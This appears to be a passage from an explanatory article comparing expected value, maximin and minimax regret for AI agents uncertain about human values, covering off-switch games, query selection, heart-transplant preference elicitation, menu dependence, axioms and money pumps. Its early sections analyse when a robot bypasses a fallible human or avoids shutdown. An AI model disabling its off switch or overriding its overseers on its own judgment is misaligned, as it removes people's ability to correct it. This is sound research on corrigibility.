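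This rule doesn't always favour deferring to the human, and it shouldn't. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because in the paper's simulations the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

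The other two rules give different results in the same game. Under minimax regret, acting can fall short of the best option by up to 8, switching off by up to 10 and waiting by up to 10e. The robot therefore waits unless the human is wrong more than 80 per cent of the time, however confident its prior. This is far too deferential. An unreliable human helps the robot only by making its choice random. If the robot can randomise for itself, her decision helps only when she's right more than half the time. A car that used minimax regret without randomising might well let the toddler switch it off, if some far-fetched candidate rated driving on as badly as H2 rates C.

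Under maximin, acting has a worst case of −8, so the robot does not bypass the human here. But if she might mistakenly allow a harmful action, waiting also has a worst case below zero, so the robot switches itself off.

| Situation | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human never wrong | Wait | Wait or switch off | Wait |
| Wrong 10% of the time | Wait | Switch off | Wait |
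| Wrong 30% of the time | Act | Switch off | Wait |
| Wrong 10%, prior on H1 of 0.99 | Act | Switch off | Wait |
| Wrong 10%, H1 the only candidate | Act | Act | Act |

The last row matters most for safety. If every candidate approves of the action, deferring to a fallible human only risks a mistaken veto, so the robot bypasses her under all three rules. Under the worst-case rules, the robot leaves the off switch working only if the designers have listed a candidate that objects to the action.

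Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off to 0 "without loss of generality". That's correct for expected value and minimax regret, but under maximin the choice of zero can change what the robot does.

The game leaves out several things that could weaken the incentive to wait. The human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide. The game also assumes that the human knows as much as the robot about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) removes this assumption and finds that an AI sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. For instance, an owner might stop a reorganisation because she doesn't know that the assistant has made a backup. Letting the two communicate never lowers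 their expected payoff, but if they can exchange only a limited amount, the AI may defer less than it would with no communication.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an AI might not defer. The AI might not value learning, like the maximin assistant that ignores free advice, or it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

### Acting, deferring or doing nothing

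*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any distribution of robot beliefs and human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that this analysis treats an irrational human as someone who tries to get the worst result for herself, and that its robot never learns her preferences. Their paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025), adds a step in which the robot learns the person's values.

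In their version, the robot sees a list of the person's past choices between pairs of options. The person sees each option's value with some random noise, so she makes more mistakes when two options are close in value. The robot uses her choices to form a probability distribution over her values. It then picks a new option and either carries it out, lets her decide, or keeps the status quo, whichever has the highest expected value.

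Deferring is always best when the person is rational and the robot is uncertain, and never best when she makes mistakes and the robot is certain. If she makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain, the robot has to weigh what her decision would reveal against the mistakes she might make. If sending messages to the robot reduces the person's utility, a robot that is certain never defers to her, even if she is rational. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who wants to keep her supervisory role shouldn't count sending those messages as a loss of utility.

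In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, a robot never deferred if it kept only a single best estimate of the person's values, as an ordinary neural network does. Robots that used one of three approximations of the full distribution all deferred in some cases and made fairly similar decisions. This suggests that a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none. However, the simulated people had values and errors of exactly the kind the robot assumed, so the test provides little evidence about a robot with a poor model of its user.

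The paper also considers a person who can't tell two options apart when their values are close. Deferring then has two possible values instead of a single average, so the robot needs a rule for comparing them with its other choices. A cautious robot defers only if the lower value, minus a small penalty for the person's imprecision, is at least as good as acting or doing nothing. A more permissive robot applies the same test to the higher value.

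Sometimes the person cannot rank the options. The archive's owner may value both tidiness and familiarity, and think neither arrangement is better without thinking they are equally good. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the robot forces her to choose, she will look error-prone, because she may answer differently each time. The robot then has less reason to defer to her, even though she has made no mistake.

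Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents designed to optimise can't distinguish incomparable options from tied ones. A slight improvement to one of two tied options should settle the choice, but it may not if the options can't be compared. Wang also argues that keeping a human in the loop isn't enough in many settings. For example, a self-driving car has to choose a path at every moment, which leaves little time for questions.

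### Choosing what to ask about

An agent that decides to ask may still have too many possible questions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh studied this problem in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), using the example of a robot that has to reach a switch and turn it off. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes involve moving boxes or opening doors, and the robot doesn't know which of these changes the user would mind. Until it's told otherwise, it treats every unknown feature as something it must not change.

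To rule out irrelevant questions, the robot first works out its best plan for each possible set of permissions. It then considers asking only about features that at least one of these plans would change, so it wouldn't ask about a box that none of them would move.

The robot may then ask one question about up to k features. The regret of a question is the most the robot could lose by asking it instead of a better question of the same size. Suppose crossing the carpet saves 10 minutes over a slow route known to be safe, moving a box and opening a door saves 7, and opening the door alone saves 4.

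| Question about two features | Worst case for this question | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | The user forbids the carpet but allows the box and door | 3 |
| Carpet and box | The user forbids the carpet but allows the box and door | 7 |
| Box and door | The user allows only the carpet | 10 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door, because that question can lose at most 3 minutes.

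Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random maps with ten carpets each. It found the question with the smallest possible regret much faster than checking every question did. A simpler heuristic builds the question in steps, each time adding all the unknown features that one chosen plan would change. It did almost as well when k was small but fell behind as k grew. When k was close to the number of unknown features, every method did well because there was little left to choose. When the user allowed each change with a set probability, the minimax-regret questions had lower average regret than the heuristic's unless that probability was very low or very high. The researchers didn't report a comparison with questions chosen to maximise expected value.

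This design keeps the safety of maximin without stopping the robot from asking questions. The robot acts only within what the user has explicitly permitted, much as each candidate has a veto in Jessica Taylor's design, and it uses regret only to choose the question. A shortcut in the calculation may therefore lead to a less useful question, but not to a forbidden side effect. This guarantee assumes that the user answers correctly. The method also assumes that the robot can ask one question, so it doesn't determine whether asking is worth interrupting the user.

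The robot in the 2018 paper starts with a safe route. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the robot may start without one, so it has to find one or prove that none exists. It aims to do this with the fewest questions on average, which reintroduces probabilities.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine regret with a prior. Their agent chooses a starting point, asks an expert to demonstrate the task from there, and aims for a policy whose regret is very likely to be small. In the archive case, C has no regret with probability 0.8, so it would satisfy a designer who required zero regret with a probability of at least 0.8. If the designer required a probability of 0.9, the lowest regret limit that C could meet would be 8, and the lowest for B would be 4.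 An assistant that had to meet a lower limit than 4 would need more information.

The agent requests the demonstration that should reveal most about where its policy falls short. Under an earlier method, the agent instead requested demonstrations in situations where the expert's behaviour was hard to predict. It could keep asking about a situation where all the actions were equally good, because the expert's choices there stay unpredictable however many demonstrations the agent sees.

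### Learning weights that can be reused

Questions chosen to reduce regret are efficient because they cover only what affects the current choice. In Regan and Boutilier's experiment, minimax regret policies came much closer to the true optimum than maximin policies, even though the agent never learned most of the reward function. But if the available options change, the parts it never learned may start to matter.

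This is the main reason Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, chose a different approach to finding out how people weigh the goals of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Regret-based questioning usually aims to pick a good option from a fixed set, but the possible allocation policies change with the patients, the supply of donors and medical practice. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore estimated weights that people could apply to policies nobody has yet proposed. They asked about hypothetical results, which didn't have to match any policy possible today.

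They also asked about the whole system's results rather than which of two patients should get a heart. Each question showed two sets of figures for six goals, including life years gained, survival on the waiting list, access for disadvantaged patients and distance travelled. Participants picked one set or said it was too close to call. The method assumes that a person's overall value is a weighted sum of the six goals. Zilberstein and colleagues justify this partly by proving that, without some such structure, the number of answers needed to find the best result for even two people can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

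In simulations, their method needed fewer questions than a minimax-regret method to estimate the weights to a given accuracy. The comparison put minimax regret at a disadvantage, because they had to adapt it to a task it wasn't designed for. It also doesn't show which method would find a good policy with fewer questions if the set of policies stayed fixed.

The study had 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, who answered about 40 questions each. Each participant's estimated weights predicted 75.8 per cent of their answers to ten further questions, or 80 per cent excluding those they had called too close. On average, life years gained had a weight of 0.37, waiting-list survival 0.28 and distance 0.04.

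Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise value under those averages. In a simulation based on records from April to December 2019, it achieved 95 per cent of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy. A policy that always chose the patient with the most life years to gain achieved 92 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on precise weights.

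Averaging the weights applies the expected value rule with an equal prior on each participant. Each person's weights add up to 1, which determines how the participants' scales compare. The 95 per cent figure uses these averages, so it could hide a large shortfall for someone with unusual priorities. Relative to the average weight, participants disagreed most about access to transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match, which had an average weight of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16.

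## What are the arguments for and against choosing by regret?

Averaging people's priorities, as in the heart transplant study, can leave someone with unusual priorities badly off. Minimax regret instead keeps the largest shortfall from the best available option, under any candidate set of values, as small as possible. Manski has argued for it in medicine, where doctors often must choose a treatment without knowing which works best. The main objection is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options the rule picks.

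### The case for regret

Minimax regret needs no prior. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025), a paper on how people and AI systems should decide when data are missing, argues that researchers often have little credible basis for a prior. It adds that there is no single best way to choose among undominated options, only reasonable ways. In the archive case, minimax regret picks a partial reorganisation (B) whatever the prior, so the designers don't have to settle whether the prior on H1 is above 0.6, where the expected value rule switches from B to a full reorganisation (C).

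The rule also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Savage imagined defending his choice to someone with a broker's tip that another option was better. He could reply that he knew the most he could lose by his choice, while the other person couldn't say the same. He found this persuasive when that limit was small compared with what the alternatives might lose, and he thought such cases were common because people can often make an observation before they act and lose little by it. The archive is a fairly weak case by that standard, because B can fall short by 4, which is half as much as C can. If the assistant could ask the owner and lose only 0.5 by doing so, the limit would drop to 0.5 and the argument would be much stronger.

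Another argument for regret is that it weighs wrongful action and wrongful inaction on the same scale, multiplying the probability of each mistake by the size of the loss. Medical researchers, by contrast, often treat the existing treatment as the default and switch only if a statistical test favours the new one. By convention, they accept a 5 per cent chance of switching by mistake and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of missing a better treatment. Manski objects that nothing in the theory of testing justifies this imbalance, and that the convention ignores how much patients lose from each mistake.

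Suppose the assistant studies the owner's habits before choosing between C and leaving the archive alone (A), and makes mistakes at the conventional rates of 5 and 20 per cent. If H2 is right, it has a 5 per cent chance of reorganising wrongly, and the average loss is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. If H1 is right, it has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly doing nothing, and the average loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2. A designer using minimax regret would accept more wrongful reorganisations in exchange for fewer missed ones, until the two average losses were equal. This is fair only if the values are right, so if nobody can undo a reorganisation, the −8 has to account for its permanence.

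### Splitting between two options

In Manski's formula for two options, minimax regret compares how much could be lost by choosing wrongly in each direction. Suppose the average result of treatment A lies between L_A and U_A, that of treatment B lies between L_B and U_B, and either could be better. Giving everyone A can fall short of giving everyone B by at most U_B − L_A, and giving everyone B can fall short of giving everyone A by at most U_A − L_B. A planner who must treat everyone alike picks the treatment with the smaller maximum shortfall.

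A planner who can divide the patients does better. If a share δ gets B, the largest shortfall is (1 − δ)(U_B − L_A) when B is better and δ(U_A − L_B) when A is better. Raising δ lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the planner makes them equal, which gives

δ = (U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

In the earlier example, with success rates of 40 to 50 per cent for the old treatment and 30 to 90 for the new one, δ is 5/7. The largest shortfall is then about 14 percentage points, compared with 20 if everyone gets the new treatment. Maximin gives everyone the old treatment instead of splitting the patients, because in the worst case both treatments have their lowest success rates, and moving any patients to the new one would reduce the overall success rate.

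A company that runs the same assistant for many people could use this formula. Suppose it can offer only A or C, and H1 and H2 now describe what the typical owner wants. Reorganising five archives in nine would limit the average shortfall to about 4.4, compared with 8 for reorganising all of them. But each owner still gets either A or C, and two owners with identical archives would be treated differently for arbitrary reasons. The split is easier to defend if the company also uses it to learn which option people prefer.

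Minimax regret can give silly advice about a single decision. In the early 1950s, Savage considered an even-money bet that American cars would stop using internal combustion engines by 1970. If he took the bet, he could lose his stake, and if he refused, he could miss out on winning the same amount, so under minimax regret he should flip a coin. Almost anyone would have refused, thinking the engines very likely to survive.

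### An unchosen option can change the choice

The best-known objection to minimax regret, made by the statistician Herman Chernoff, is that its choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. Suppose the assistant finds an old backup that it could use to restore the archive's arrangement from ten years ago. This option, D, is worth −15 under H1 and 12 under H2.

| Option | Value under H1 | Value under H2 | Largest regret without D | Regret under H1 with D | Regret under H2 with D | Largest regret with D |
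|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave as is | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 12 | **12** |
| B: reorganise part | 6 | −2 | **4** | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| C: reorganise all | 10 | −8 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| D: restore backup | −15 | 12 | – | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Under minimax regret, the assistant picks B when D is unavailable but switches to A when D is added, even though A was already available and it never picks D. Savage compared this behaviour to a shopper who asks for a duck instead of a chicken after hearing that the butcher also has geese. The expected value rule picks C from both menus, and maximin picks A from both.

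The change happens because the best value available under H2 rises from 0 to 12, which adds 12 to the H2 regret of every old option. B is still 6 better than A under H1 and 2 worse under H2. But every old option now has its largest regret under H2, so minimax regret compares A with B as if only H2 mattered. Maximin has the same fault, since it ignores H1 from the start.

An AI system's menu isn't fixed in advance, because the system searches for its options. An assistant that searches a little longer may discover D, reject it and still change its mind about B. Its choice can therefore depend on how much computing time it has. Someone who wants the archive left alone could also exploit this by adding an option like D to the menu.

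Randomising doesn't remove the problem. If D were worth −40 under H1 and 10 under H2, an agent free to randomise would switch from mixing B and C to choosing A alone, even though it would never choose D.

### Replies to the menu objection

One reply is that the menu may carry information. If the owner made the backup last month, she may care about the old arrangement, which gives the assistant a reason to be more careful. But an agent with a prior can treat the backup as evidence for H2, just as it could with the archive's present arrangement. Starting from 0.8 on H1, it would choose D if the backup's existence were more than 6 times as likely under H2 as under H1. It wouldn't change its choice if the software made backups automatically for everyone. Under minimax regret, the assistant switches to A in either case, so the reply justifies changing the choice when the backup is evidence of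 what the owner wants, but not changing it regardless of whether it is.

Savage defended the rule differently. He thought people used it as a rule of thumb when their probabilities were too vague to show what was best, and that nobody claimed it picked the best option. He also thought menu dependence made more sense for a group. For example, a banquet committee that is about to order chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck. If H1 and H2 are the views of two people who share the archive, adding D raises what the second person gives up under any other option, which might reasonably affect the bargain between them. It's harder to see why adding D should affect the choice among the other options when the only question is what one owner wants.

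Some economists accept menu dependence and study what kind of agent would show it. Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008) gives axioms for an agent that anticipates regret but can also judge some states more likely than others. One special case is minimax regret with a set of priors, where the agent calculates each option's average regret under every prior in the set and picks the option whose highest average is lowest.

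If p is the probability of H1, the average regrets of A, B and C are 10p, 2 + 2p and 8 − 8p. When the designers think p is between 0.7 and 0.9, the highest average regrets are 9, 3.8 and 2.4, so the assistant picks C, which has the lowest. If they think p is between 0.5 and 0.9, C's highest average regret rises to 4 and the assistant picks B. Adding D, with its original values, changes neither choice. With an upper limit of 0.9, adding D makes the assistant switch to A only if the lower limit is below 0.25.

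If there is only one prior, menu dependence disappears. An option's average regret is the average of the best achievable values minus the option's own average value. The first term is the same for every option, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising expected value. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) uses this link to test whether an agent perceives ambiguity, meaning that it has no settled probabilities. The test is whether supposedly irrelevant options affect the agent's choices.

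These results make minimax regret more precise and show that it isn't arbitrary, but they don't establish that an agent ought to follow it. Anyone who finds the switch from B to A absurd can reject the axioms that allow it. Letting choices depend on which options are available may also cause problems when an agent makes a series of choices, partly because its choices between pairs of options can form a cycle. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) examines how far an agent's choices can depend on its opportunities and still be consistent over time.

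A designer could avoid the problem by fixing a benchmark for each candidate in advance, such as 10 for H1 and 0 for H2. The assistant would then pick B whether or not D is available. But this turns the rule into maximin with each candidate's zero point set at its benchmark, so somebody has to justify the benchmarks.

### What each rule gives up

Milnor compared the rules by listing axioms, or conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy. He studied agents that have no probabilities for the candidates, so his version of the expected value rule weights them equally.

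| Axiom | Meaning | Expected value, equal weights | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The agent can rank all the options on a menu without contradiction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | The names and order of options and candidates make no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong domination | An option worth more under every candidate ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Tiny changes in the values can't reverse a clear preference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
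| Linearity | Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every value, changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | Randomising between two equally ranked options is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Special row adjunction | A new option doesn't change how the old ones rank, provided it isn't the sole best option under any candidate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
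| Column duplication | Listing a candidate twice changes nothing | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Column linearity | Adding a constant to every value under one candidate changes nothing | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Row adjunction | A new option never changes how the old ones rank | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Each rule breaks exactly one axiom. Minimax regret breaks row adjunction, but an added option can change the ranking of the others only if it is better than all of them under at least one hypothesis. D can change the ranking because it is the only option worth more than 0 under H2. An option worth −15 under H1 and −1 under H2 could not change it, because it isn't the best option under either hypothesis.

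An agent with a real prior can satisfy the last three axioms together if it divides a candidate's probability among any copies of that candidate. But it violates symmetry, because when it thinks H1 is more probable than H2, swapping the values under H1 and H2 changes its choice. This is a fault only if the agent has no reason to treat the candidates differently.

In *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, Puppe and Schlag (2006) characterize maximin and minimax regret with eight axioms each. The rules share six of these: ordering, symmetry, domination, convexity, continuity and column duplication. Maximin is the only rule that satisfies these six along with full row adjunction and a weak independence condition, and minimax regret is the only one that satisfies them along with special row adjunction and a stronger independence condition. So a designer choosing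 between the rules must decide whether it is worse for a choice to depend on the other options available, as it can under minimax regret, or on where each candidate value function's zero is set, as it can under maximin.

Puppe and Schlag's proofs for maximin and minimax regret both require the possible values under different states to overlap. For example, if the only possible values are 0 and 1 in a bad state and 10, 20 and 25 in a good one, a rule that ignores the bad state and takes the worst case over the remaining states satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. Symmetry is the only one of those axioms that compares values between states, and it doesn't apply when the ranges don't overlap. Puppe and Schlag find that minimax regret needs comparable values too, even though each regret is a difference within a single state. If the rival value functions H1 and H2 have no common scale,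 the axioms don't single out either rule.

### The independence axiom and Savage's argument

The expected value rule has its own axioms, and the most disputed is independence. It requires an agent that prefers X to Y to also prefer a gamble between X and a third option Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X. The two gambles differ only if Z doesn't come up, in which case the agent gets either X or Y, and it already prefers X.

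Minimax regret breaks this axiom. From the original menu, the assistant ranks C above A, because C's largest regret is 8 and A's is 10. If each option is replaced with an even gamble between itself and C, C stays the same, while A becomes a coin flip between A and C, with an average regret of 5 under H1 and 4 under H2. The assistant prefers the coin flip to C, although it prefers C to A. A has its largest regret under H1 and C has its largest under H2, so mixing them lowers the maximum. A defender of regret would call this hedging, while a defender of independence would point out that the coin will select either A or C, and the assistant thinks A is worse.

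The rule does better when the agent doesn't control the coin. Suppose there is an even chance that a colleague will carry out C whatever the assistant decides. This halves every option's regret under both candidates, so the assistant still picks B. Puppe and Schlag use this version of independence to single out minimax regret. They also interpret it as consistency over time, since the agent makes the same choice whether it chooses before or after learning what the colleague did.

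Maximin fails even this version. Suppose there is an even chance someone else will take over and produce a result worth 0 under H1 and 20 under H2. The averages for A, B and C become 0, 3 and 5 under H1, and 10, 9 and 6 under H2. The worst cases are now 0, 3 and 5, so the assistant switches from A to C because of a possible takeover it can't affect.

Savage used a related condition, the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result whenever some event doesn't happen, an agent should choose between them by looking only at what follows if the event does happen. He proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy this principle and several other axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility, with a single probability for each event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to argue from such theorems. One can claim that each axiom is an obvious requirement,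 or that the axioms follow from choosing suitable means to one's ends.

The theorem supports averaging, but it's less helpful for finding a prior over values. Savage could infer a unique set of probabilities from an agent's choices because he assumed each outcome is worth the same in every state. That assumption fails when the states are candidate values, since the reorganised archive is worth 10 under one candidate and −8 under the other. The agent's choices then show only the combined effect of the prior and the units, which Fallenstein and Stiennon called loudness.

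An older argument for averaging, that it does better in the long run, is also weaker when an assistant serves one owner for years. A gambler's good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many bets, but whichever of H1 and H2 is true of the owner stays true from one decision to the next. If H2 is right, the assistant will be wrong about her in the same way again and again. The argument works better for a company with many users, if the prior matches how common each set of values is among them.

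### When nobody can defend a prior

Critics of expected value reply that an agent may have no good reason for any particular probability. In the encyclopedia's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing in the evidence seems to support 0.3 over 0.5 as the probability that the next item will be toothpaste.

People also act as if some probabilities were missing. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, questioned the claim that a rational person can reduce all uncertainty to numerical risk. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think the probability of black is below one third. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow",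 which suggests they think it is above one third. No single probability fits both choices, which together violate the sure-thing principle.

These choices fit an agent that judges each bet by its lowest average payoff across a range of probabilities, but they don't give minimax regret the same support. If each possible mix of balls counts as a separate state, either bet in a pair can fall short of the other by up to a third of the prize, so the rule ranks the two bets equally in both pairs.

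Others argue that an agent can derive a prior from its ignorance. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, shows that two axioms behind expected utility imply that an agent with no information about the states must act as if all the states were equally probable. But this is the Laplace rule again, so the agent's choice depends on how the designers divide up the candidates.

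How serious the problem is depends on where the candidates come from. If thousands of people have asked for help with an archive and 80 per cent of them wanted a full reorganisation, 0.8 is a defensible prior for the next person who asks. Nobody has figures like that for a question people have never faced. Even then, the agent may not need an exact number. C has the highest average for every prior above 0.6, so designers who are confident that the probability lies between 0.65 and 0.95 can choose C without agreeing on a more precise figure.

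### The prior hidden in a regret policy

Wald's complete class theorem limits how far an agent can avoid priors. If there are finitely many candidates and options, and the agent may randomise, every undominated policy maximises expected value for some prior. With infinitely many candidates, the theorem needs further technical conditions, and some undominated policies may only be limits of policies that maximise expected value. Conversely, any policy that maximises expected value for a prior that gives every candidate positive probability is undominated.

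The finite case is easier to see on a graph with the value under H1 on the horizontal axis and the value under H2 on the vertical axis. A is at (0, 0), B at (6, −2) and C at (10, −8), and randomising between them gives every point in the triangle they form. The undominated policies lie on its upper right edge, which runs from A to B to C. For a given prior, all the points with the same average lie on a straight line, and the best policy is where the highest such line touches the triangle. Every policy on the upper right edge is best or tied for best under some prior.

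The randomised policy with the lowest maximum regret chooses B with 80 per cent probability and C with 20 per cent, so it lies on the edge between B and C. When the prior on H1 is 0.6, every point on that edge has the highest available expected value, so this policy is optimal for an agent with that prior.

The theorem also reveals another problem with adding D, which is worth −15 under H1 and 12 under H2. If the agent can't randomise, adding D changes the minimax regret choice from B, which is best in expectation under many priors, to A, which is best under none. B has a higher expected value than A whenever the prior on H1 is above 0.25, and D does whenever it is below about 0.44. Neither option dominates A on its own, but choosing B with probability 5/7 and D with probability 2/7 does, because that mixture is worth 0 under H1 and 2 under H2.

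If it can randomise, it always acts as if it had a prior, but the prior depends on the menu.

| Menu | Best randomised regret policy | Largest average regret | Prior on H1 that makes it optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80% B, 20% C | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| A, B, C and D (−15, 12) | 71% B, 29% D | 10 | 0.4 |
| A, B, C and D (−40, 10) | A | 10 | 0.2 to 0.25 |

This makes it hard to treat the hidden prior as a belief, because finding a backup that the software made automatically is no reason to lower the probability that the owner wants a tidy archive from 0.6 to 0.4.

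Savage found the same oddity in a standard estimation problem, where someone sees x successes in n trials and wants to estimate the success rate with the smallest possible squared error. The obvious estimate is x/n. The minimax estimate is (x + √n/2)/(n + √n), which is the same as adding √n imaginary trials to the data, half of them successes. With 100,000 trials, it adds about 316. The minimax estimate then has a smaller average squared error than x/n only if the true rate is within about 0.04 of a half, and the improvement is at most 0.64 per cent. If the true rate is 0.6, its average squared error is 3.5 per cent higher than that of x/n. The number of imaginary trials also grows with the size of the study, although the size of a study is no evidence about the success rate.

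These examples favour stating a prior openly. People can criticise a stated prior, compare it with what users turn out to want and update it, while a hidden one can change without anyone noticing. If the designers had good evidence for a probability of 0.8, the mixture of B and C would average 4.8, compared with 6.4 for C alone.

But the theorem doesn't specify which prior to use, and a prior of 0.6 wouldn't reproduce the regret policy. With that prior, B, C and every mixture of the two have the same average, 2.8, so an agent using the expected value rule could just as well choose C, which can fall short by 8. The prior explains why the regret policy's mixture isn't wasteful, but only a concern with regret gives a reason to choose that particular mixture, which limits the shortfall to 3.2.

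The designers can still use the hidden prior as a check. If their evidence puts the probability of H1 between 0.5 and 0.7, a policy that behaves as if the probability were 0.6 is reasonable, and they give up little on average to protect against large shortfalls. If the evidence clearly supports 0.8, they would give up an average of 1.6 to reduce the largest shortfall from 8 to 3.2, and they would have to decide whether that protection is worth the loss.

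## Can an agent that follows each rule be exploited?

Designers who give up some average value for protection can at least see that loss in advance. A rule can also lead an agent into a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) relates money pumps to the Dutch book, a trade that an agent accepts even though it loses in every possible state of the world.

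### A money pump against minimax regret

An agent that follows minimax regret can be exploited by a money pump because how it ranks options depends on which options are available. Suppose the agent considers three candidate sets of human values and has to choose among three options.

| Option | First candidate | Second candidate | Third candidate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
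| Y | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If only X and Y are available, X falls short of the better option by 0, 2 and 1, and Y by 3, 0 and 0, so the agent prefers X. If only Y and Z are available, Y falls short by 1, 0 and 2, and Z by 0, 3 and 0, so it prefers Y. If only Z and X are available, Z falls short by 2, 1 and 0, and X by 0, 0 and 3, so it prefers Z.

Suppose the agent holds Z, and a trader offers Y in exchange for Z and a fee of 0.4. The fee could be a little of the owner's money, as long as it's a loss of 0.4 under every candidate. The fee raises Y's largest regret from 2 to 2.4 and lowers Z's from 3 to 2.6, so the agent accepts. It then swaps Y for X and X for Z, paying the same fee each time. It now holds Z again and has lost 1.2, whichever candidate is right. The same trades would go through with any fee below 0.5.

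An agent that can randomise can still be exploited. It would accept each of these offers with probability 0.52, so the trader would only need to make more of them.

The money pump fails if the agent knows the full menu. With X, Y and Z all available, each has a largest regret of 3, so the agent has no reason to pay for a swap. The pump also fails if the agent plans ahead, because it can see that completing the cycle leaves it with Z minus 1.2, which is worse than keeping Z under every candidate. If it works backwards from the last offer, it sees that accepting X would lead it to pay again for Z, so it stops at Y, having paid one fee for an option it prefers to the one it had. The pump works only on an agent that treats each offer as a separate choice between two options. An assistant that handles each request without remembering the last could easily be such an agent.

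Maximin can't produce such a cycle, because it ranks options by a single score each. X, Y and Z score 0, 1 and 3, so the agent would pay to move from X to Y or from Y to Z, but never to move back. The expected value rule also gives each option one score. With equal priors all three options average 3, so the agent wouldn't pay for any of these swaps.

This protection lasts only while the table stays fixed. Before the third candidate is listed, the worst cases are 4, 2 and 3, and a maximin agent will pay up to 1 to swap Z for X. Once it is listed, the agent will pay up to 3 to swap back. A trader who could get the candidate listed and removed at will could repeat this indefinitely. An agent using the expected value rule can be exploited in a similar way if its probabilities change without good reason. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* notes the well-known result that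 an agent can be led into a sure loss over time if it doesn't update by Bayes' rule. This rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by how likely the evidence is under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

### Changing the plan after a signal

An agent can also lose by abandoning its own plan. Jessica Taylor gave an example with two candidates and a signal about which is right. In an archive version, the owner wants files sorted either by date or by subject. The right choice is worth 5 and the wrong one 0, while a mixed scheme is worth 3 whichever the owner wants. The assistant will soon see a log of the owner's searches, which points to the right candidate 75 per cent of the time.

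If the assistant follows the log, it gets an average of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever candidate is right. That is more than the 3 from the mixed scheme, so following the log is the best choice under all three rules, at least with equal priors. The assistant then receives the log, which indicates dates.

| Measure | Follow the log, judged beforehand | Mixed scheme, judged beforehand | Follow the log, judged afterwards | Mixed scheme, judged afterwards |
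|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal priors | 3.75 | 3 | 3.75 | 3 |
| Worst case | 3.75 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Largest regret | 1.25 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The owner might still prefer sorting by subject, so sorting by date has a worst case of 0 and a largest regret of 5. An assistant that reapplies maximin or minimax regret at this point chooses the mixed scheme. The log makes a preference for subjects less probable but doesn't rule it out, and neither rule takes probabilities into account.

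Before seeing the log, an assistant that foresees this would give up as much as 0.75 to commit itself to following the log. That may be worthwhile if the commitment holds. But suppose a trader sells it the commitment for 0.7 and then, after the log arrives, offers to release it for another 0.4. The assistant accepts, chooses the mixed scheme and ends up with 1.9. It would have had 3 if it had ignored the trader and chosen the mixed scheme, so it has lost 1.1 for certain. An assistant that expected the second offer would see that the commitment was worthless and wouldn't buy it.

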